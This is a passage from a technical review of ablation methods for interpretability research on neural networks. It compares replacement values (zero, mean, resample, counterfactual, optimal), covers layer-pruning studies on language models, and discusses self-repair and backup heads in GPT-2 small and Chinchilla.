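Zeroing adds 26 to the loss on average. Replacing the activation with its mean, 5, adds 1, and no constant does better. This 1 is the variance of the component's output, and it is the increase due to deletion itself. Zeroing adds 25 more because 0 is far from anything the component outputs. Resampling draws the correct number half the time, which adds nothing, and the wrong one half the time, which adds 4, so it adds 2 on average. That is twice the increase from using the mean, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one.

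Li and Janson show that replacing a component's value with its mean is optimal for squared loss whenever the output is linear in that value, with coefficients that are independent of it. Real networks have nonlinear layers, which make the optimal replacement differ from the mean. In the table, the component still writes 4 or 6, and only the next step changes.

| Next step outputs | Zero | Resample | Mean | Optimal constant |
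|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 (at 5) |
| $\max(0, a-5)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 (at 5.5) |
| distance of $a$ from 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 (at 4 or 6) |

In the second row, the original output is 0 when the component writes 4 and 1 when it writes 6. Setting the component to its mean of 5 always gives 0, as if it had written 4 every time, whereas setting it to 5.5 gives an output halfway between 0 and 1. Mean ablation does worse in the third row, where the original output is always 1, so the network doesn't use the difference between 4 and 6. Mean ablation still produces an error of 1 because the component never writes 5, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the information mattered.

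### The comparison on GPT-2 small

To see how much this matters in a language model, Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP sub-layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with other names chosen at random. They measured loss as the KL divergence between the ablated and intact outputs.

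| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal gap is provably no larger than the zero, resample or mean gap, and the experiment shows how much smaller it is. For the median component, optimal ablation avoided almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing, without giving the model any information about the prompt. Mean ablation, the mildest of the other three, typically did three times as much damage as optimal ablation.

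For locating information, the ranking of components matters more than the size of the gaps. Zeroing ranks components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so the two methods could lead a researcher to different heads. Resampling and mean ablation match the counterfactual ranking about equally well, although resampling does more damage. Optimal ablation matches it best. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that a real network has no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason, so this agreement is reassuring but doesn't validate either method. The optimal and counterfactual gaps are close for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal one, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

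Resampling performs poorly on this task because the prompts follow several sentence templates, so the replacement at a given token position often comes from a different kind of word. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a task with a single template, in which the model completes a year so that it is later than one already in the prompt.

### Damage from the size of the edit

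Even a mean ablation can cause damage largely unrelated to lost information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this on an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks. Mean ablation changes a block's output by some vector. The control applied the same vector at the same place in the network with its entries shuffled, which preserves the vector's length but destroys its relation to what the block had computed.

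In the smallest model, mean ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The 90% interval for the difference, averaged over the 12 blocks, was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In some layers of DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change, so the test can detect lost content. Ablating a single MambaVision block does so little damage that there was not much to detect, but a researcher who had run only the ablations would have read the differences between blocks as differences in what they contribute.

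Kousar and Zia also tried resampling, which changes the output about $\sqrt2$ times as much as mean ablation does, for the same reason that the example above gave 2 rather than 1. Accuracy fell significantly more than under mean ablation for seven of the 12 blocks, and did not fall less for any block.

### Locating factual recall

Replacement values matter just as much in activation patching, where they determine the corrupted run. A well-known version adds strong noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restores clean activations a few layers at a time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares noise with swapping in another subject. With noise, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL produced a clear peak around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with swapping, where nothing stood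 out at that layer. On the indirect-object task, noise made one early head appear harmful, although other evidence shows that it helps. The head normally detects the repeated name, but under noise it mostly stopped attending to that name.

Li and Janson repeated the factual-recall experiment with an optimal constant in place of the subject's embeddings. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, where the intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%. They then restored the attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the best result with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant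 also made the effects of single layers visible, with layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8% when restored alone.

The constant separates important from unimportant layers much more sharply. Part of the high recovery may come from the method, since Li and Janson trained the constant to minimise the loss remaining after restoration. That training also favoured recovery in the middle layers, so it is less likely to explain the low scores there.

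### What the better replacements cost

Optimal ablation requires training to find the replacement constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which takes many forward and backward passes for each component. The result holds only for the dataset and loss used in training. Gradient descent may also miss the best constant, so the measured gap in loss between the ablated and original models may be larger than the smallest possible gap. A small gap is therefore more informative than a large one. If a constant does nearly as well as the real activations on new prompts, the model can do without the component's variation on that task, though it may still need the constant.

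A trained constant, like a patch, may activate a dormant route. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant ways of doing the same thing would waste capacity. Their argument is plausible but not proof, and the risk grows when researchers tune constants for many components at once.

Counterfactual ablation needs no training, but someone has to write the pairs of prompts. The method works best when the two prompts match at nearly every position, which many behaviours don't allow. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the activation at "city" is replaced with the one at "a". Swapping the order of two directions or misspelling a word causes similar problems. The researcher also has to judge what to change for each new task.

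### Matching the replacement to the question

Zero is the right replacement value for testing whether a component can be deleted from the model, because zeroing simulates deletion. Mean ablation simulates replacing the component with a fixed bias, which takes almost as little compute to run. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used both methods in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to shrink GPT-2 small for the task of completing three-letter acronyms. Accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20% of the parameters with zeroing, but with mean ablation they could remove 33%, leaving two attention heads and all the MLPs, and the model still got every validation example right.

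A well-matched counterfactual is the most direct way to test whether a model uses a component's information about a particular property, such as which name appears twice. The result supports a claim about that property, whereas a total ablation doesn't show which of the component's contents mattered. Optimal ablation is better when no good counterfactual pairs exist, or when the question is whether any of the component's varying output matters on a task. Mean ablation is reasonable for initially screening hundreds of components, with optimal ablation reserved for those that appear important.

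Resampling is a useful check on the mean because it inserts activations the component actually produced, while an average may be a value it would never produce. Resampling needs several draws per input. When comparing two conditions, the researcher should use the same draws in both, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does, so that chance differences between replacements don't affect the comparison. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places zero, mean and resample ablation on one scale and shows that the amount of signal each removes varies from prompt to prompt. There is little reason to use noise for locating information, except to compare with older results.

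Tests of sufficiency need the most care, because they replace everything outside a chosen set of components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components that contributed most to a prediction in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The prediction changed in 81% of cases when their activations were replaced with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled activations. When Oskin kept only those components and replaced the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled activations. Most of what this model writes at a position works against the predicted token. Zeroing the other components removes that opposition and overstates what the chosen set can do, so a sufficiency result that rests on zeroing alone is weak.

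With text, the researcher must also choose between one replacement for all token positions and a separate one for each. Averages for each position fit the network better but can leak information about the input. If only one prompt in the reference set is 20 tokens long, the average at position 20 is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They leave the first position alone because it holds the same start marker in every prompt, so its activation carries no information about the input.

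## Removing whole layers

Skipping a layer is the simplest ablation to run, because the residual stream passes through unchanged and the only decision is which layer to skip. It is also the least selective, because it removes everything the layer writes to the stream, at every token position. If layer 12 writes the grammatical number of "keys", it probably writes much else that is lost too.

If layer 5 has already marked "keys" as plural, layer 13 can still read this from the stream when layer 12 is skipped. A model can therefore do without what layer 12 adds and still depend heavily on information that passes through that layer.

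The damage also spreads. With layer $\ell-1$ gone, layer $\ell$ has to work from the stream as it stood one step earlier:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-2} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-2}).$$

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) that this mismatch affects every later layer. In a 32-layer model, skipping the second layer changes the input of 30 others, while skipping the 31st changes the input of only one. Early layers therefore tend to look more important, regardless of what they compute.

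*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures this knock-on effect directly by skipping a layer and recording how the computations of later layers change. Nearly every layer mattered for predicting the current token, but the layers in the second half depended very little on one another. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters similarly underuse their depth, though it describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

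### Ways to choose the layers

The direct method is to skip each layer in turn. *POP* (2026) defines a layer's importance as the rise in average loss on a sample of text when that layer alone is missing, which takes one evaluation per layer. Much of the work on layer removal comes from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a model to make it smaller and faster, and pruning researchers often use scores that avoid even this cost. The best known is block influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, define as one minus the average cosine similarity between the stream entering a layer and the stream leaving it:

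$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right].$$

The average is over texts and token positions. A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream scores near zero, and the method deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

Block influence is measured without ablation, which is a weakness for locating information because a layer can score low even when the model's answer depends on it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine between the stream before and after the layer is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995, so the layer scores 0.005. That small vector could still be what makes the model write "are" instead of "is". The score also ignores changes in length. A layer that doubled the stream would score zero, although everything later layers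 add would then count for half as much. *SimDiff* (2026) combines similarity with a separate measure of the size of the change for this kind of reason.

Deep layers can be expected to score low even before training. Men and colleagues show that in a freshly initialised transformer that normalises before each sub-layer, the length of the residual stream grows with the square root of depth while the updates stay about the same size, so later updates change the stream's direction less. They use this to explain why deep layers are redundant, but because it holds before the model has learned anything, it isn't evidence of which layers a trained model uses. When Naim and colleagues used cosine similarity to choose layers in their own removal method, deleting two layers lowered Llama's accuracy on easy science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%.

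Deleting a contiguous run of layers tests whether the network can do without them. Gromov and colleagues measure the angle between the residual stream vectors at the last token before and after each run of $n$ layers, then delete the run with the smallest angle. Deleting a run can reveal work that neighbouring layers share, which skipping single layers would miss, but it doesn't show where in the run that work happens.

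The greedy method of Naim and colleagues tries removing each layer in turn, keeps the removal that leaves the highest accuracy on a validation set, and then repeats this on the smaller model. The result is a set of layers, not necessarily adjacent, that the model can do without on one particular task.

These methods identify different layers as important. According to *PCC* (2026), rules based on cosine similarity tend to select consecutive layers, while those based on perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) select scattered ones. *BUDDY* (2026) found that the importance of layers in Llama-2-7B varied dramatically depending on whether it was measured by perplexity or a gradient-based estimate, and on which of two text collections was used. A claim such as "layer 21 is redundant" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the selection rule, the measure and the text used.

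Removing one sub-layer at a time is more informative than any of these, because attention moves information between positions and the MLP does not. Men and colleagues did this for the last layer of Llama-2-7B on 100 samples from books. Perplexity was 7.60 for the intact model, 7.65 without the attention sub-layer, 12.35 without the MLP and 13.37 without either. The layer's importance for this measure lies almost entirely in its MLP, which they think works as part of the final classifier over tokens. Removing attention and the MLP separately raises perplexity by 0.05 and 4.75, but removing both raises it by 5.77, which is more than the sum.

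### The pruning results of 2024

Experiments in 2024 suggested that language models hardly needed many of their deep layers. Gromov and colleagues deleted runs of layers from seven open models and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. This drop came after they had removed 45–55% of layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Briefly fine-tuning the pruned models to repair the join between the remaining layers improved MMLU accuracy only modestly.

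Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning, and its MMLU score fell from 45.39 to 43.96. They concluded that some layers contribute little to the network's function. Gromov and colleagues more cautiously proposed that either training fails to make good use of the deep layers or the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge.

Both papers contain results that should have limited these readings. Removing the same nine layers cut Llama-2-7B's score on XSum, a summarisation task, from 19.40 to 0.67. In a 4-bit version of the model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 41. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 43.17 to 43.35. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths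 word problems, as soon as they removed any layers.

They considered whether deep layers are needed for reasoning or whether errors build up whenever a model writes many tokens before answering. To find out, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat over a range of layer removals. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers are needed for reasoning, but it is fairly weak evidence because the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, against about 69% when it answered directly.

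### Scoring answers or generating them

Multiple-choice tests usually compute the probability of each option and count the most probable one as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. A damaged model therefore keeps its score as long as the right option still ranks first among the four. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the scoring method matters. They removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and evaluated the models on the same MMLU questions in three ways: by the likelihood of the options, by the likelihood of the answer as a continuation of the text, and by letting the model generate its answer.

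With either likelihood measure, only the earliest layers appeared to matter. When the models had to generate the answer, removing middle and deep layers also substantially reduced performance. The questions, weights and removed layers were the same, so the difference in which layers appeared to matter came from the measure alone.

Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates how fragile pruned models are. They are right if the goal is to use the pruned model, but that doesn't make generation the better measure for locating knowledge. To generate an answer, the model must also follow the requested format, stay on the subject and stop, and a deep layer might matter for any of these. Likelihood is a more direct measure of which layers help a model tell a right answer from a wrong one.

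Their results on other tasks vary just as much:

| Task | Model | Layers whose removal hurt | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value paired with a key | LLaMA-3.1-8B | the first few | 0.8 |
| The same | LLaMA-1 7B | the first two, and less so some middle ones | 0.6 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | early | 0.3 |
| Choosing the answer to a maths problem (MathQA) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | early and middle | 0.06 |
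| Writing the solution to a maths problem (GSM8K) | Qwen3-8B | notably 6, 23 and 35 | more than 0.5 |
| The same, with step-by-step prompting | LLaMA-3.1-8B | early and middle | about 0.6 |

The retrieval result is the clearest. LLaMA-3.1-8B almost always found the right value when any one layer after the first few was removed. For mathematics, Song and colleagues emphasise the middle and deep layers. This fits their Qwen3-8B results but not their LLaMA results, where removing layers in the first half caused the large drops. The general rule that knowledge is in shallow layers and reasoning is in deep ones therefore does not hold across models.

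Removing single attention heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B (layer 35, counting from 0) lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 0.6, whereas removing the whole attention sub-layer from the last layer of Llama-2-7B hardly affected perplexity. The experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason not to assume that a conclusion about the last layer in one experiment holds in another.

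### Arithmetic, syntax and long reasoning

A wrong answer to a word problem could come from bad arithmetic, a failure to plan, or text that has degenerated into repetition. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* by removing one layer at a time from a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. Removing particular layers sharply lowered scores in mathematics and programming, and these layers differed between the models. In Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely fluent near the sharp drops. By contrast, removing layer 24 of Mistral made the model produce rambling text after a valid answer, without a matching drop in its scores.

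They then gave the models 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced both the probability of the correct token and the share of problems on which it ranked first. Long generation can't explain these drops, because only the first token was examined. One pruned model set up a word problem about chickens correctly and then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. Removing layer 23 of Qwen made unbalanced parentheses much more common in its code. These narrow tests are much better evidence of what a layer contributes than a drop on GSM8K is.

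Some of the damage was hard to reverse. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 51.1%. Fine-tuning on GSM8K itself raised the pruned Llama from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. The scores before fine-tuning are the relevant ones for locating information, because retraining can teach the remaining layers a new way to compute the answer.

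Longer reasoning is even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with thinking budgets of 512 to 8,192 tokens. Intact models score higher with larger budgets. Qwen3-8B still benefited from larger budgets after losing one layer, but not after losing two or three. In s1.1-7B, removing one layer substantially reduced the benefit and raised the share of responses stuck in verbatim loops from 0.3 to 0.83. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples almost eliminated these loops but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking.

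Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn, tested the model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and found that almost every layer mattered. This makes AIME24 good for detecting damage from pruning but poor for locating anything in the model. A solution thousands of tokens long needs nearly everything the model can do, so nearly any damage will spoil it. Small differences between layers also mean little, because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

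### Removals that raise accuracy

Removing a layer sometimes improves a model's performance. When Naim and colleagues removed the third layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, its accuracy on a harder selection of GSM8K problems rose from 39% to 59%. Their greedy method chose different layers for different tasks. In the same model, it removed only layer 21 for MMLU, but layers 19, 20, 21, 29 and 32 for easy science questions. It chose the same layers with 500 and 1,000 validation examples, which suggests that the differences between tasks are not due to sampling.

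When the prompt included eight worked examples, the intact model scored 60.67%, and removing a layer never improved on that. The gain from skipping layer 3 therefore doesn't show that the layer interferes with arithmetic, since a better prompt fixed the same problem. The problem may have been the length of the answers. Naim and colleagues allowed 200 tokens for each solution, and a model that writes long explanations would run out of tokens before reaching the result. They did not test this explanation.

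Lucie 7B, a model tuned for French conversation, went from 13% to 54% on MMLU after losing eight layers. Guessing would give 25%, so the intact model must often have failed to reply with one of the four letters the prompt required. Removing the layers may have changed the form of the model's answers far more than the information it stores. A rise in accuracy shows that a layer's output was hurting performance on this measure with this prompt, but not how.

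### Sets of layers

Single-layer effects can't simply be added to predict what happens when several layers go. If layer 11 only refines what layer 10 has written, removing both costs little more than removing layer 10. If they do the same job independently, each looks dispensable and the loss appears only when both are gone. (Later layers can also offset a removal by changing their own contributions, which is the subject of the next section.)

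Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, give a small worked case, using perplexity on text from books:

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.9845 |
| 10 | 14.9915 |
| 11 | 15.0154 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.4535 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.4279 |

Layers 27 and 10 are the least important when removed individually, but the best pair to remove is 10 and 11. Once layer 10 is gone, removing layer 11 adds 0.436 and removing layer 27 adds 0.462, so layer 11 becomes the less important of the two. A greedy search misses the best pair even if it retests every layer after each step, because it removes layer 27 first and never restores it. The differences are tiny, and Ding and colleagues calibrated their method on only ten text samples, so the example is better evidence that the ranking can change than that these particular layers interact.

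Their solution borrows the Shapley value from game theory. For a set $S$ of retained layers with performance $u(S)$, the contribution of layer $i$ is

$$\Delta_i(S) = u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S),$$

and the Shapley value averages this over the possible sets. A 32-layer model has more than four billion of them, so Ding and colleagues measure a sample and train a small network to predict the rest. The models they prune this way generally have lower perplexity than those pruned with block influence.

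The average has a drawback for locating information because most of the sets in it correspond to badly damaged models. A layer might matter a great deal in those models but contribute little to the intact one. For a claim about how the intact model works, it is more useful to skip single layers first and then test all pairs among the few candidates. Eight candidates require only 28 extra runs.

### What a drop supports

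Suppose that skipping layer 12 lowers the logit difference between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". This is evidence that the model needs something layer 12 computes to prefer "are" as strongly as it does on this prompt. As with any ablation, the result doesn't show that the missing information is the plural, because layer 12 might instead keep the residual stream in a form that later layers can use.

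A drop in performance after a layer is removed does not show that the layer stores anything. Gromov and colleagues instead draw an inference from cases where performance holds up. If removing a layer leaves question-answering intact, they infer that its weights are not necessary for storing the knowledge that the questions require. This inference is sound, but the layer may still store that knowledge if the network has a second copy elsewhere.

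The largest drops in performance are often the least informative. Skipping one of the first layers harms almost everything, because all later layers depend on its output. Song and colleagues found that removing early layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B ruined key–value retrieval, and they took this as a sign that retrieval ability resides there. But removing early layers also lowered the model's score by up to 0.3 on HellaSwag, which involves no such lookup. Naim and colleagues report that removing early layers brought accuracy on commonsense questions close to zero. Guessing on a question with five options gives 20% accuracy, so a model that scores near zero has stopped producing valid answers. If removing the same layer also breaks subject–verb agreement, that is not evidence that the layer has a specific role in representing grammatical number.

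Testing the damaged model on unrelated tasks shows whether a removal harmed one ability or the model in general. In the experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, the summarisation benchmark XSum serves as this check. Single-layer removals that ruined mathematics or code mostly left summarisation stable, and summaries suffered mainly when the removal made the model's text degenerate in general. If removing a layer harms arithmetic but leaves summaries good, that layer is a reasonable candidate for something arithmetic needs. The nine-layer removal of Men and colleagues fails the check because it reduced the XSum score to almost nothing, so an experiment on that model could not locate much.

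A control task should resemble the target in format and difficulty, because harder tasks tend to fail first under any kind of damage. Summarisation is a loose match for arithmetic. For the sentence about the keys, tense would be a closer control. After "Yesterday the key to the cabinet", the model should prefer "was" to "is". The position and most of the words are the same, and the measure is again a difference between two logits. If skipping layer 12 removes 60% of the number preference and 55% of the tense preference, the layer isn't specific to number. If it removes 60% and 5%, number may still just be the more fragile of the two. Finding another layer where skipping reduces the tense preference but not the number preference would rule that out.

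## When the rest of the network compensates

A component may do important work even if removing it barely changes the output. For example, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, both counted from 0) copies the correct name to the output in the indirect object task, which uses sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the head's effect on the logit difference between the two names. Replacing its output with its output from a prompt containing three unrelated names lowered the difference by only 0.29. They then ran the model on the prompt with unrelated names and inserted the head's output from the original prompt, which raised the difference by 2.58. The head has the largest effect of all 144 heads when they restore its output, but only the twelfth largest when they remove it.

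### Redundancy and self-repair

A network can keep its answer after an ablation because another part already carried the same information (redundancy) or because later components change what they contribute (self-repair). Suppose heads in layers 5 and 6 both signal that the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be plural, and a neuron in layer 12 needs only one of these signals. If a researcher removes the layer 5 head and the layer 6 head's output stays the same, the signal was redundant. In self-repair, a later head, such as one in layer 9, would begin to copy the plural because the layer 5 signal is missing.

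In Heimersheim and Nanda's second imaginary circuit, either signal is enough, and this redundancy means that removing one component at a time misses both. The heads that carried spatial extent in the astronomy model AION-1 posed a similar problem. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports that in transformers trained to sort, removing any one of a group of components lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, but removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. Ye calls this 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the group with a single component. It would be fairer to compare the group's effect with the sum of the single effects.

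A single attention head can compensate for an ablation when several positions hold the same value. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If an ablation removes the first position's score, the softmax moves all the weight to the second position and the output is still 1. The output drops to 0 only if both scores are removed. Ablating an earlier component that only draws attention to the first position would therefore make that component seem useless.

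### Direct and total effects

To detect self-repair, a researcher needs to separate a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the component's own term in the sum that makes up the correct token's logit, with everything else held fixed, including the final normalisation's divisor, which stays at its value from the unablated run. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in that logit when the researcher ablates the component and lets every later part of the network recompute.

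A head that only tells later heads where to look may have no direct effect and a large total effect. Self-repair produces the opposite pattern. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A negative result for a head that was helping means that the ablation also damaged later components.

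This calculation misses redundancy like that in the plural example. The heads in layers 5 and 6 act through the neuron in layer 12, so both may have a direct effect of zero, and removing either leaves the logit unchanged. The formula then gives zero self-repair, as it would for two heads that do nothing.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-documented case of compensation came from the indirect object task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, called "name movers", attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages over prompts with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

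They then looked for heads that directly affected the answer after this removal, and called the eight with the strongest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their clean outputs during the removal reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the change in their outputs did support the answer. This reduction is only about half of the rise in their direct contribution, which suggests that other components adjust in turn.

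Some of the heads called backups may be redundant rather than self-repairing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 9.0 cannot respond to their removal, because none of the name movers is in an earlier layer. But when the name movers are removed, head 10.2's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

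Backup heads explain only part of the recovery. GPT-2 small also has two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that one of them, head 10.7, mainly suppresses words that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already predicting. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of the correct name, so the head suppresses it less. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task. Backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers haven't copied it.

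### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also break later computations. In most layers, the total effect was smaller.

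In one example, ablating the attention sub-layer of layer 18 made the attention sub-layer of layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Most other attention sub-layers hardly changed. Late MLP sub-layers, which had been lowering the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

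The share of compensation from MLPs changed with the depth of the ablation. When the ablation was at layer 23 of 32, MLPs provided almost all the compensation, and the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in that compensation.

These results also ruled out the first explanation for backup heads. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla 7B compensates despite being trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

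A toy model in the same paper shows why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. A component produces $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later component always erases the earlier one's contribution, and $y$ is 0 with or without an ablation. If $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, $y$ is always $u$. In both cases, the direct effect of $x$ is large and its total effect is zero. But with erasure the information never reached the output, so a large direct effect does not prove that the output depended on the component.

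### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, in models from several families, and again found self-repair in many later layers. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's original direct effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

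Part of it occurred even when no later attention head or MLP could respond. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, because components that support the same prediction tend to point the same way. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the one after it, the change in the correct logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

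Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.5, which the smaller divisor scales up by 2% to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with a resampled value, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

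Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to MLP neurons that oppose earlier components. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the opposition, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, different prompts involved different neurons, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

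### Opposition before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue for a common explanation, in which components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and the ablation merely removes that opposition. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it gives only one measurement. With a single measurement, a component that switches on when a signal disappears can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

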